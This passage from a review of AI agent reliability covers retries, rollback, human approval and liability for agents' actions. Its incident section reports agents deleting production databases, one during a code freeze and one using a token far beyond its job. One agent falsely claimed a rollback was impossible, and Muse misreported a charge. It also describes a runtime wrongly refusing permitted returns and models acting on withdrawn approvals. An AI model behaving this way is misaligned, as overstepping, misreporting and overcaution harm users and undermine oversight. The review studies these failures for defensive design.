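| The charge went through and the reply was lost | 45% | One charge | Ruled out | – |
| The charge will go through at 90 seconds | 5% | Nothing | 9% | 2 |

The list is empty, which rules out the second state. A retry would be right in the first state but would charge the customer twice in the third. The runtime forbids a retry even though the third state has a weight of only 9%, and would still forbid it at 0.1%. It can still wait and read the list again at 120 seconds. If the list is empty then, only the first state fits, and the runtime allows a retry. If the list shows a charge, only the third state fits, and the task is complete.

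This resembles Liu and colleagues' rule for deciding on a single retry, but Zhu and colleagues apply theirs to every action in a task, including compensations. They also add a planner, which looks up to six decisions ahead and picks the permitted action that gives the best chance of finishing the task with proof. The weights affect only this choice. For example, while the runtime waits for the charge to settle, the planner may have it work on another part of the task that doesn't depend on the charge.

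The runtime certifies a task as complete only if every state that is still possible satisfies the goal and no request still in transit could change that. If the service gives no limit on delays, a delayed charge always remains possible, so the runtime won't certify the task however long it waits.

The same reasoning applies to DART, another design from 2026, which issues certificates for rollbacks in agents that use tools. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a certificate cannot by itself show that an unanswered request to an outside service has ended.

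### How much the planner added

Zhu and colleagues first tested their runtime without a language model, on 37 simulated cases. The runtime's planner completed 28 cases with proof. Three simpler methods also completed 28. One checked and waited in a fixed order, another followed rules based on what each service offers, and the third looked only one step ahead. A method that stopped immediately completed two cases, neither of which needed further action.

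All four active methods used the same safety check, and none caused a new violation. The planner spent 188 units in simulated fees, compared with 192 for the rules based on service features, but it took 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, while the rules took 0.14 seconds. In this test, the safety check mattered more than how a method chose among the permitted actions, and a short list of sensible rules was enough to make that choice.

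The planner looks more useful in the second test, where two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, chose the actions. Each model handled 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and the list of possible action types, and once with the planner's suggested next step as well. The safety check blocked unsafe choices in both versions.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and the planner's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
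| Tasks completed with proof | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

No case went better without the advice. The gain came from 8 of the 19 types of task, and the two versions tied on the other 11.

The advice clearly helped these models, but suggestions from the simple rules might have helped them as much, since those rules had matched the planner in the first test. Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

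For models of this size, it may be even better to leave the model out and let code choose the recovery steps. The rules must have solved at least 20 of these 29 cases, even if they solved all eight of the other cases in the original 37. Each model solved 15 with the planner's advice. The models could make only eight proposals per case and the rules could make far more decisions, but the rules averaged fewer than three actions per case. Stronger models might close this gap.

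### When the runtime has wrong information

All of these results depend on the information the developers gave the runtime beforehand. The prototypes need different information, and errors in it are discovered in different ways.

| Prototype | What somebody must supply | Result of an error | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SagaLLM and RAC | The tool that undoes each action, and its inputs | A booking or message remains after the rollback | The firm, when a bill arrives, or whoever received the message |
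| Atomix | The resources each call touches, how reversible it is and how to undo it | Conflicting changes, or messages that should not have gone out | The runtime, if a compensation is missing; otherwise the people affected |
| STRATUS | A way to undo each command, and measurements that cover everything important | Damage that the severity score doesn't include | Users of the service, unless an alert goes off |
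| Zhu and colleagues' runtime | Every possible result and delay of every request, including later attempts | A duplicate charge that the runtime believed to be safe | The runtime, if it observes something impossible; otherwise the customer |

Zhu and colleagues' runtime requires the most information about the service it calls. In the example, its model had to specify that no charge could arrive later than 90 seconds after the timeout. If a charge can take 150 seconds, the runtime retries too early, as would any runtime that relies on too short a bound. It stops with an error when an observation fits none of its states, but an empty list at 120 seconds does fit, so it doesn't stop. Few payment services publish enough information to fill in such a model.

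Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by putting deliberate mistakes into Atomix's descriptions of its tools.

| Mistake | Result in 200 trials |
| --- | --- |
| The description lists too many resources | No violations, but more waiting |
| The description lists too few resources | 66 violations of the rules for shared records |
| The wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible effects that should not have happened |
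| No compensation | 35 irreversible effects left behind, with an alert |

Listing too many resources only causes delay, because Atomix makes transactions wait for unrelated work. Listing too few is dangerous, because Atomix can't detect the omission. For example, if a tool changes both a booking and a customer's credit, but its description mentions only the booking, two agents can spend the same credit. Atomix also relies on the orchestrator to raise the frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues made it do so too early, all 200 trials committed changes in the wrong order.

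Assigning the wrong class to an action did less damage here than in the earlier test, where Atomix sent 300 of 500 invalid messages, probably because the runtime should have stopped every message in that test. Even one wrong class still removes the protection that the action needs.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *POLAR* that treating every doubtful tool as irreversible, the obvious precaution, can hurt task performance. Before allowing a call, their runtime checks for a way to reverse it, using labels that a person has written for each tool. It blocks the call if there is no way to reverse it or the available way is too poor. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer service, task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

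The runtime did worst in the online shop. The labels marked returns and exchanges as having irreversible outside effects, so the runtime refused them, although customers often had the right to request them. With gpt-oss-120b, it blocked 150 attempts to return an order, and the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. It did better with weaker models on airline tasks, but a version that blocked almost every booking change gained just as much there. The benefit may therefore have come from general caution rather than the labels.

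Strict labels don't prevent the opposite mistake either. Kang and colleagues note that their runtime can approve an irreversible call if its author forgot to label the irreversible part and another label indicates a way to undo the call. Wrongful refusals are easier to find, because a customer whose return the agent refuses will probably complain, and the firm can then correct the label. A room that RAC never cancelled, because it had no record of a matching undo tool, goes unnoticed until the hotel charges for it.

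## Incidents and usage data from deployed agents

The best-documented failures of deployed agents are deletions of live databases. In these cases the service did what the agent asked, so it was soon clear that the action had happened. Duplicate charges, which agents easily produced in experiments, rarely appear in public reports. A single incident can also have several causes, such as a request whose outcome the agent doesn't know, a wrong action that clearly succeeds, and the loss of a backup along with the original data.

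### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held real data on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything, and according to SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

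The agent had seen some database queries return nothing before it ran the destructive commands. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", which doesn't explain how it interpreted the empty results. Agents in Li's experiments also misread empty results, but they were checking whether a request had worked, whereas SaaStr mentions no timeout or lost reply. The commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and production, which SaaStr had not realised.

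The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), though SaaStr doesn't record how long this took. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have had no basis for its answer.

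Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate the development and production databases. Replit now gives a published app its own production database, while the editor keeps using the development one. This separation protects live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions.

### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes what happened after he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deploy a second website using Terraform on the evening of 26 February 2026. Terraform creates cloud resources from a written description and lists them in a state file, which works much like an agent runtime's journal. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate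 from the course platform, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month by sharing infrastructure.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing platform and planned to build everything again. He recalls in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan included about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent had begun creating them before he could stop it. This left an unknown number of duplicates alongside the real platform.

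Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into the folder Terraform was using. When some deletions were difficult, the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev let it run because he believed the file still listed only the duplicates. The file now listed the production platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers.

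Deleting the database also deleted its automated backup snapshots. Grigorev upgraded his support contract with Amazon's cloud company, AWS, which raised his bill by about 10%. Support staff answered in 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table.

The duplicates were created because the Terraform state file was missing, and the deletion happened because the file no longer matched the task. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage. Every night, he exports a backup that Terraform does not manage and tests that a copy of the database can be restored and queried.

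### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was fixing a routine problem for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

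The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. One request deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with the task the agent was doing.

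The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Stripe was still billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database. Restoring the database had left Stripe's records unchanged, just as restoring an agent's checkpoint leaves outside services unchanged. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

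Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps offsite backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Recovery therefore took up to three days. The 30 hours given in many accounts is how long Crane had been waiting when the post went out.

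The damage also depended on whether the agent used Railway's dashboard or its API. Anyone who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, through a delayed-deletion process that Abdelwahab had described in February, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available, but both say this token had far more access than its job required.

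### A hotel room booked twice

The closest public case to the firm's timed-out charge involves Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. A journalist described it in The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details here come from a machine-written French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), so they are less certain than those of the other three cases.

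The journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When shown a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two bookings for the same stay, and hotel staff cancelled one so that the journalist would not have to pay another $408 plus taxes.

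A lost acknowledgement followed by a repeat would explain all of this, but so would two bookings made before the error appeared. Le Fil IA doesn't give the order of events. Either way, Muse reported a definite failure when it should at most have reported an unknown outcome. A customer who believed that message might well have asked for another booking.

### What caused the damage

| Incident | Unknown outcome | Wrong action that plainly succeeded | Backup lost with the data | Who repaired it |
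| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | No sign of one | Yes | No, although the agent claimed so | Lemkin, time not reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Only in the interrupted setup | Yes | Yes, except for a copy hidden from the customer | AWS, 24 hours |
| PocketOS | No | Yes | Yes, except for Railway's offsite copy | Railway, up to three days |
| Muse hotel booking | Probably | Unclear | Does not apply | Hotel staff, time not reported |

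In most public cases, as in the first three, the agent did the wrong thing and the service carried it out, so better retry rules would not have helped. Deleting a volume is idempotent, so a retry does no further harm, but the first deletion can still be disastrous. Another case with Muse had the same cause but could not be repaired. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the agent agreed a price for an item on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising. The sale could be called off, but the buyer would still have the address. Meta is investigating whether Muse had permission.

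Neither Grigorev nor Crane knew that one fault could destroy their backups along with their databases. AWS and Railway could restore the databases only because they held copies that neither the agents nor the customers could reach. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practitioner reports, Jarmak (2026) advises engineers to put the recovery path outside the failure domain, the set of things that one fault can destroy together.

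In *Remediation*, Vanlightly asks whether an agent should repair its own mistakes or leave the repair to someone else. These incidents support leaving it to someone else. Replit's agent ruled out a rollback that was available, Muse denied a charge that the customer could see, and people did the repair in all four cases.

### Why duplicates rarely become news

A duplicated action is much easier to miss than a deleted database, which stops a business and may lead the founder to describe the disaster online within a day. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that a second email sent after a timeout returns the same success code as the first, so even automated tests pass.

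The customer is therefore likely to find the duplicate first. They probably complain about a billing error, and the small firm's bookkeeper refunds $200. Neither has much reason to investigate whether an agent, a client library or a person sent the second request. Even a firm that investigated might see too few cases to notice a pattern. At one duplicate per 10,000 charges, a firm making 1,000 charges a month would see about one a year.

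The scarcity of reported duplicates is weak evidence that they are rare. They may still be rare, since many payments go through services that recognise repeats.

Companies don't publish every problem they know of. According to internal Meta posts cited in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Muse gave users made-up information about purchases and sent them chats apparently meant for other people. The public learned of these problems only because Reuters saw the posts.

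A company's own staff may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI. Amazon maintained that only one involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A count of AI incidents at Amazon could therefore include one, several or none of that week's outages, depending on the definition used.

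Public incident databases inherit these gaps because they rely heavily on news coverage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but omits the later recovery. The AI Incident Database groups five reports on the Replit deletion, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), as one incident, but anyone counting articles would count it five times. Such databases are useful for learning how failures happen, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many agent tasks went well or how many failures went unreported.

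### How many actions are irreversible

Companies that sell models can count agents' actions directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. It classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved.

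Claude labelled each call separately, using the instructions and conversation around it. Anthropic's researchers checked the labels against internal data where they could, but for privacy reasons they could not inspect the customers' data themselves. They found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. They also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspect that many of the riskiest calls were security tests.

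A share as small as 0.8% is sensitive to labelling errors. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.4% of all calls as irreversible, half of the reported share would be errors. Any irreversible calls it missed would, by contrast, make the reported share too low.

The incidents show that this judgement is hard to make from a single call. In April, Railway's customers could not undo a volume deletion made through the API. Within days they had 48 hours to undo one, though the request itself need not have changed. Similarly, the `terraform destroy` command is the same whether the state file lists a few duplicates or a whole company's infrastructure. A classifier would need the service's current rules and the contents of the state file.

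The 0.8% is also a share of calls, so it doesn't show how many tasks include an irreversible call. Suppose 1,000 tasks take 50 calls each, and 400 of the 50,000 calls are irreversible. Those 400 calls could be spread over 400 tasks or concentrated in 20. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times. If the firm's billing task takes five calls and one of them sends the confirmation email, 20% of the task's calls are irreversible.

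Anthropic did not report how many calls timed out, how many agents repeated them or how many duplicates resulted. Its data would be poorly suited to measuring these, because the researchers could not reliably link separate API requests into complete sessions and retries by a client library would not appear in it.

### What practitioners and researchers report

Surveys of practitioners add little information about how often these incidents occur. Perera and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues with 306 participants, which concluded that reliability in production agents "is an unsolved challenge", but unreliability can mean anything from a wrong answer to a lost reply. Anthropic cites the same team's finding that these agents tend to be simple and supervised by people, which probably means fewer duplicate actions go unnoticed.

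Rollback is rare in research too. Ding and colleagues surveyed work on memory and state in agents and found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism. They say their collection maps the field but isn't exhaustive. It also covers only research works, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how many commercial agents can roll back.

A firm can measure its own rate of duplicates without waiting for better surveys. If every attempt carries the identifier saved for the intended charge, the firm can compare its journal with the payment service's records at the end of the month. An identifier with two charges is a duplicate, and one with none is either an omission or a charge still in progress. Dividing the number of duplicates by the number of intended charges gives the rate, which neither the payment service nor the model company can calculate alone. The firm can add idempotency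 keys before it has this result. Jarmak argues that engineers can justify some controls before anyone has measured how common a failure is, and adding a key is far less trouble than charging a customer twice.

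## Human approval, stopping and rollback when actions cannot be undone

People can oversee an agent by approving its actions in advance, or by reviewing the results and undoing mistakes. Reviewing afterwards is less work, but it depends on finding mistakes in time. A firm that compares its records at month-end will find a duplicate charge while it can still refund it. But if the agent emailed the wrong customer, the same check would reveal the mistake weeks after the customer read the message.

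### Reviewing results instead of approving actions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* for reviewing results. People find it hard to judge code or a network request before it runs, but they can often recognise a wrong result at a glance. Patil and colleagues accept that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

The GoEX runtime relies on two protections. Undo reverses an action if the user rejects its result. Damage confinement limits what the agent can do when no undo exists, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

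For databases, GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a clean rollback but may make other users wait. It can also commit the change and later run a reverse operation written by a model. GoEX tests that operation on a small copy of the database first, because the model may get it wrong.

For web services, GoEX looks up the call that reverses an action in a table. If the table has no entry, a model writes the reverse call, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say this allows the model "to be wrong at most once" for each kind of call. One failure is acceptable when the agent has renamed a file, but not when it has paid the wrong supplier. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it.

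Undo works only if somebody finds the error soon enough. Let *w* be the time during which the service allows an undo, *d* the delay before somebody notices the error, and *r* the time needed to carry out the undo and confirm it. The firm can recover only if

*d* + *r* ≤ *w*.

Suppose an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. Every working day, the agent books one flight at 15:00 and the bookkeeper reviews new bookings at 9:00. A cancellation takes up to an hour.

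| Flight booked | Reviewed | Detection delay | Time left to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Wednesday, 9:00 | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| Friday, 15:00 | Monday, 9:00 | 66 hours | None |

The review catches mistakes in time on four days out of five. The firm could require approval for flights booked on Fridays and leave the rest to the morning review.

This assumes that the bookkeeper can see the mistake in a list of bookings. If the agent chose the wrong weekend and only the traveller knows the right one, the mistake goes undetected until the traveller opens the itinerary, which could be a week later. Reviewing the list more often wouldn't shorten that delay.

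Other windows are much longer. According to U.S. Bank, the time limit for disputing a card charge is often around 60 days from the statement date. If the firm charged a customer's card twice on 3 March and the statement was dated 31 March, the customer would have until about 30 May to dispute the extra charge. Undoing a mistake can still become harder within the window, because other work builds on it. If the agent books a hotel to match the wrong flight, the firm has two bookings to cancel.

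### What a stop button leaves running

If the bookkeeper notices a mistake as it happens, stopping the agent prevents its new requests, but a request the payment service has already accepted may still take effect. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that withdrawing the agent's credential doesn't cancel a submitted request, because only the service carrying it out can do that. Another agent that received part of the task may also keep working.

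Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check permission when they accept a request from those that check it on commit, when the change takes effect. If a charge waits in a queue for 90 seconds, only the check on commit can detect that permission was withdrawn during the wait.

| When the bookkeeper withdraws permission | Service checks on acceptance | Service checks on commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
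| Before the service accepts the request | No charge | No charge |
| While the request waits in the queue | The charge goes through | No charge |
| After the charge | The charge stands | The charge stands |

The reviewer checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) covers whether revoking a task stops calls that are pending or in flight, or only calls that start later. A firm that uses an outside payment service has to get the answer from that service.

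*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) sets out the conditions for certifying that a withdrawn permission will have no further effects. Every service involved must refuse requests made under that permission after a cut-off, and account for each relevant request it accepted before then. Any work still carrying the permission must end or continue under a separate, valid one. Nobody can issue the certificate if any service cannot account for its requests.

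A system can also accept a known maximum delay before the withdrawal of an approval takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a design in which an approval service issues a single-use reservation that another service can use without checking with the approval service again. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of a common time, the reservation can be used up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after it is issued. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to within one second, an approval withdrawn immediately after the reservation is issued could still be used for up to 62 seconds.

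A good way to stop an agent is to block new side effects but let the runtime keep listening for replies and checking the status of unfinished requests. Shutting down the whole runtime is worse because nothing records the replies that arrive afterwards, which creates more unknown outcomes. The firm also has to decide who may run compensations. If it stops an agent halfway through booking a trip and revokes its access to the hotel's system, the agent can no longer cancel the room, so somebody else needs that access.

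### Approvals that go stale

An approval can become outdated while the agent waits or retries. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that the application approves for payment before the firm puts the vendor on a blocklist. The request has not changed, but the approval no longer reflects what the firm wants. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust their own operation. After the same fixed delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system, so the age of an approval is a poor guide to whether it is still valid.

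Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval software and the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents run an approved call without checking the approval again. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting a script after a user had approved running it. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, one product ran a command with arguments it hadn't shown the user.

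Models don't reliably catch outdated approvals. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the simulation withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid permission. Each figure is out of 36 runs, except those marked for Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused some requests.

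| Model | No signal of the change | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column overstates how careless the models were, since their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. The last column is a better measure, and it shows that the models other than GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't look up the status even when they could. It is much safer for the service to check the approval in the same step that carries out the action, because it can then block the action whatever the model does.

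### Approvals that get used twice

If the bookkeeper approves one purchase and the request times out, a retry can result in two purchases. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem without a timeout, when an agent allowed to buy one item passes the job to two others and each buys one. They propose reserving the item before sending the request. Checking the remaining allowance and reducing it must happen in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same item. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, because the agent may already have bought the item.

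EffectMatch, the runtime that Zhang and colleagues built, also marks an approval as used before it sends anything. A crash doesn't restore the approval, so a retry can't reuse it. This prevents a second purchase, but if the first request never arrived, the firm has bought nothing and the bookkeeper has to approve another attempt.

If the service accepts idempotency keys, the runtime can avoid this by attaching the approval to a key. Repeats of the saved request then count as one use, and a request with any other key needs a new approval. The approval should expire no later than the key, so that a late answer can't authorise a second payment.

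A runtime that waits for approval also has to decide what to do when the answer arrives. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes saving the exact call and running it unchanged, which stops the model from rewording it but doesn't catch changes outside the call. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design that repeats every permission check and keeps the action's original budget reservation, so it doesn't reserve the money twice. The system treats no answer within a set time as a refusal. For payments, the two approaches work best together.

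The bookkeeper also needs enough information to give a sensible answer, and may guess if the prompt is only "Payment timed out. Retry?" Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff to a person list the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do and the actions the person may take. For a payment, it should also show when the key expires.

### Can a runtime tell that an action is irreversible?

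To decide which actions need approval, the runtime has to identify the ones that cannot be undone. Labels written by people are often wrong or incomplete. Research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, offers definitions of irreversibility that don't need a label for each action.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state *s* that the agent produced with a baseline *s*′, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. The penalty measures how many states the agent can no longer reach:

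*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) ∑ₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *S* is the set of all states, and the sum runs over every state *x* in it. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. An action that closes off no states has a penalty of 0.

Suppose the agent posts a confidential price in a chat channel, a customer reads it, and the agent then deletes the message. If the model of the world records only whether the message is in the channel, it has two states. The agent can reach both states whether or not it posted the price, so the penalty is 0.

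Including whether the customer knows the price gives four states. If the agent had done nothing, it could still reach all four. After the leak, it can reach only the two in which the customer knows the price, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The measure detects the leak only if somebody includes the customer's knowledge in the model, and the chat service has no field for that.

The other definitions have the same weakness. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes penalising an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The leak counts only if one of those goals, such as negotiating a better deal, depends on the customer not knowing the price.

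*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict which of two observations came first. If the network can't predict the order, the change between them is probably reversible. When a message leaks information and is then deleted, the channel looks the same as it did before the message, so the network could easily class the leak as reversible. It can make the opposite mistake if the observations include a clock or a growing log, because their order is then always obvious and every action looks irreversible.

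These measures suit office work less well than puzzles and simulations, where the state contains everything that matters. A safer rule for messages is to treat them as irreversible once somebody outside the firm could have read them, even if the service lets the agent delete them. Deleting a Slack message, which Patil and colleagues give as an example of undo, works only if nobody has read it.

A preview can reveal effects that neither the agent nor its supervisor expected. EffectMatch can run a database command without committing it, list all the changes it makes and compare them with the changes the application approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, marking an invoice as paid also triggers an unapproved notification, so EffectMatch cancels both changes. In a test on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect commit. The method needs a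 database that can hold changes back, so it can't preview a charge at a payment company that offers no such feature.

### How attentively people approve

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company made a different mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

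Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't show that people were careless, since most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was rejected by 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%). The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

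Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only slightly in this test, from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just six commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also sells the product, and the experiment didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

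Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that users should approve the instruction they give an agent rather than each transaction. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase, and Wagman says this makes an agent only "a faster checkout button". A Visa executive quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* also expects users to want this change, and imagines an agent asking, after a thousand approved purchases, whether the user wants it to stop checking.

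The evidence supports asking for fewer approvals, but not removing them for irreversible actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people push back when a question covers a meaningful decision, although the reason may be that plans contain more mistakes. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

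If about 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's usage data, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would need approval for about four of them. If the firm's billing agent emails 60 customers a day, it could hold the emails and give the bookkeeper one list of names, addresses and amounts to approve. The runtime would request approval again only if an entry changed.

Wagman's own proposal also keeps some approvals, since the user's instructions could include a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Spending limits are a cruder version of the same idea. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes plans to let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and choose when the agent needs approval. A cap limits the loss from many small mistakes, but a $200 cap would still let the agent buy a $150 nonrefundable ticket for the wrong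 weekend.

### What the law requires and who pays

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

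An agent that sends ordinary invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the article is a useful standard. An agent that stops with a charge still in the payment service's queue may not be in a safe state. The power to reverse an output is of little use once the output has caused a payment that nobody can recover. A person who approves every prompt without reading it formally meets the requirement but provides little oversight.

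In the United States, who pays for an agent's mistake depends on the type of payment. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under its text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a transfer is generally not "unauthorized" if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. BankersOnline's *Unauthorized Authorized Debits* quotes official guidance that the consumer is fully liable if such a person exceeds the authority given.

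It is unclear whether the same rule applies to software. If it does, a consumer whose agent overspends would have no claim against the bank for an unauthorized transfer. CBA, a trade association for American consumer banks, says it is uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents' payments. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may end up carrying the risk without intending to.

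Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a credit card payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions. But consumers can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears that loss. Chargeflow, which sells help with disputed charges, says in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does.

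The firm's double charge is simpler because the firm is the merchant and owes the customer $200. The hardest cases are purchases the user authorized and the seller delivered, but which don't match what the user asked for. Wagman says no rule decides who bears that loss and suggests assigning it to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For a duplicate payment, that would often be the company that built the runtime, if the service accepts idempotency keys and the runtime didn't send one. If the service doesn't accept keys, there is a stronger case for assigning the loss to the service.

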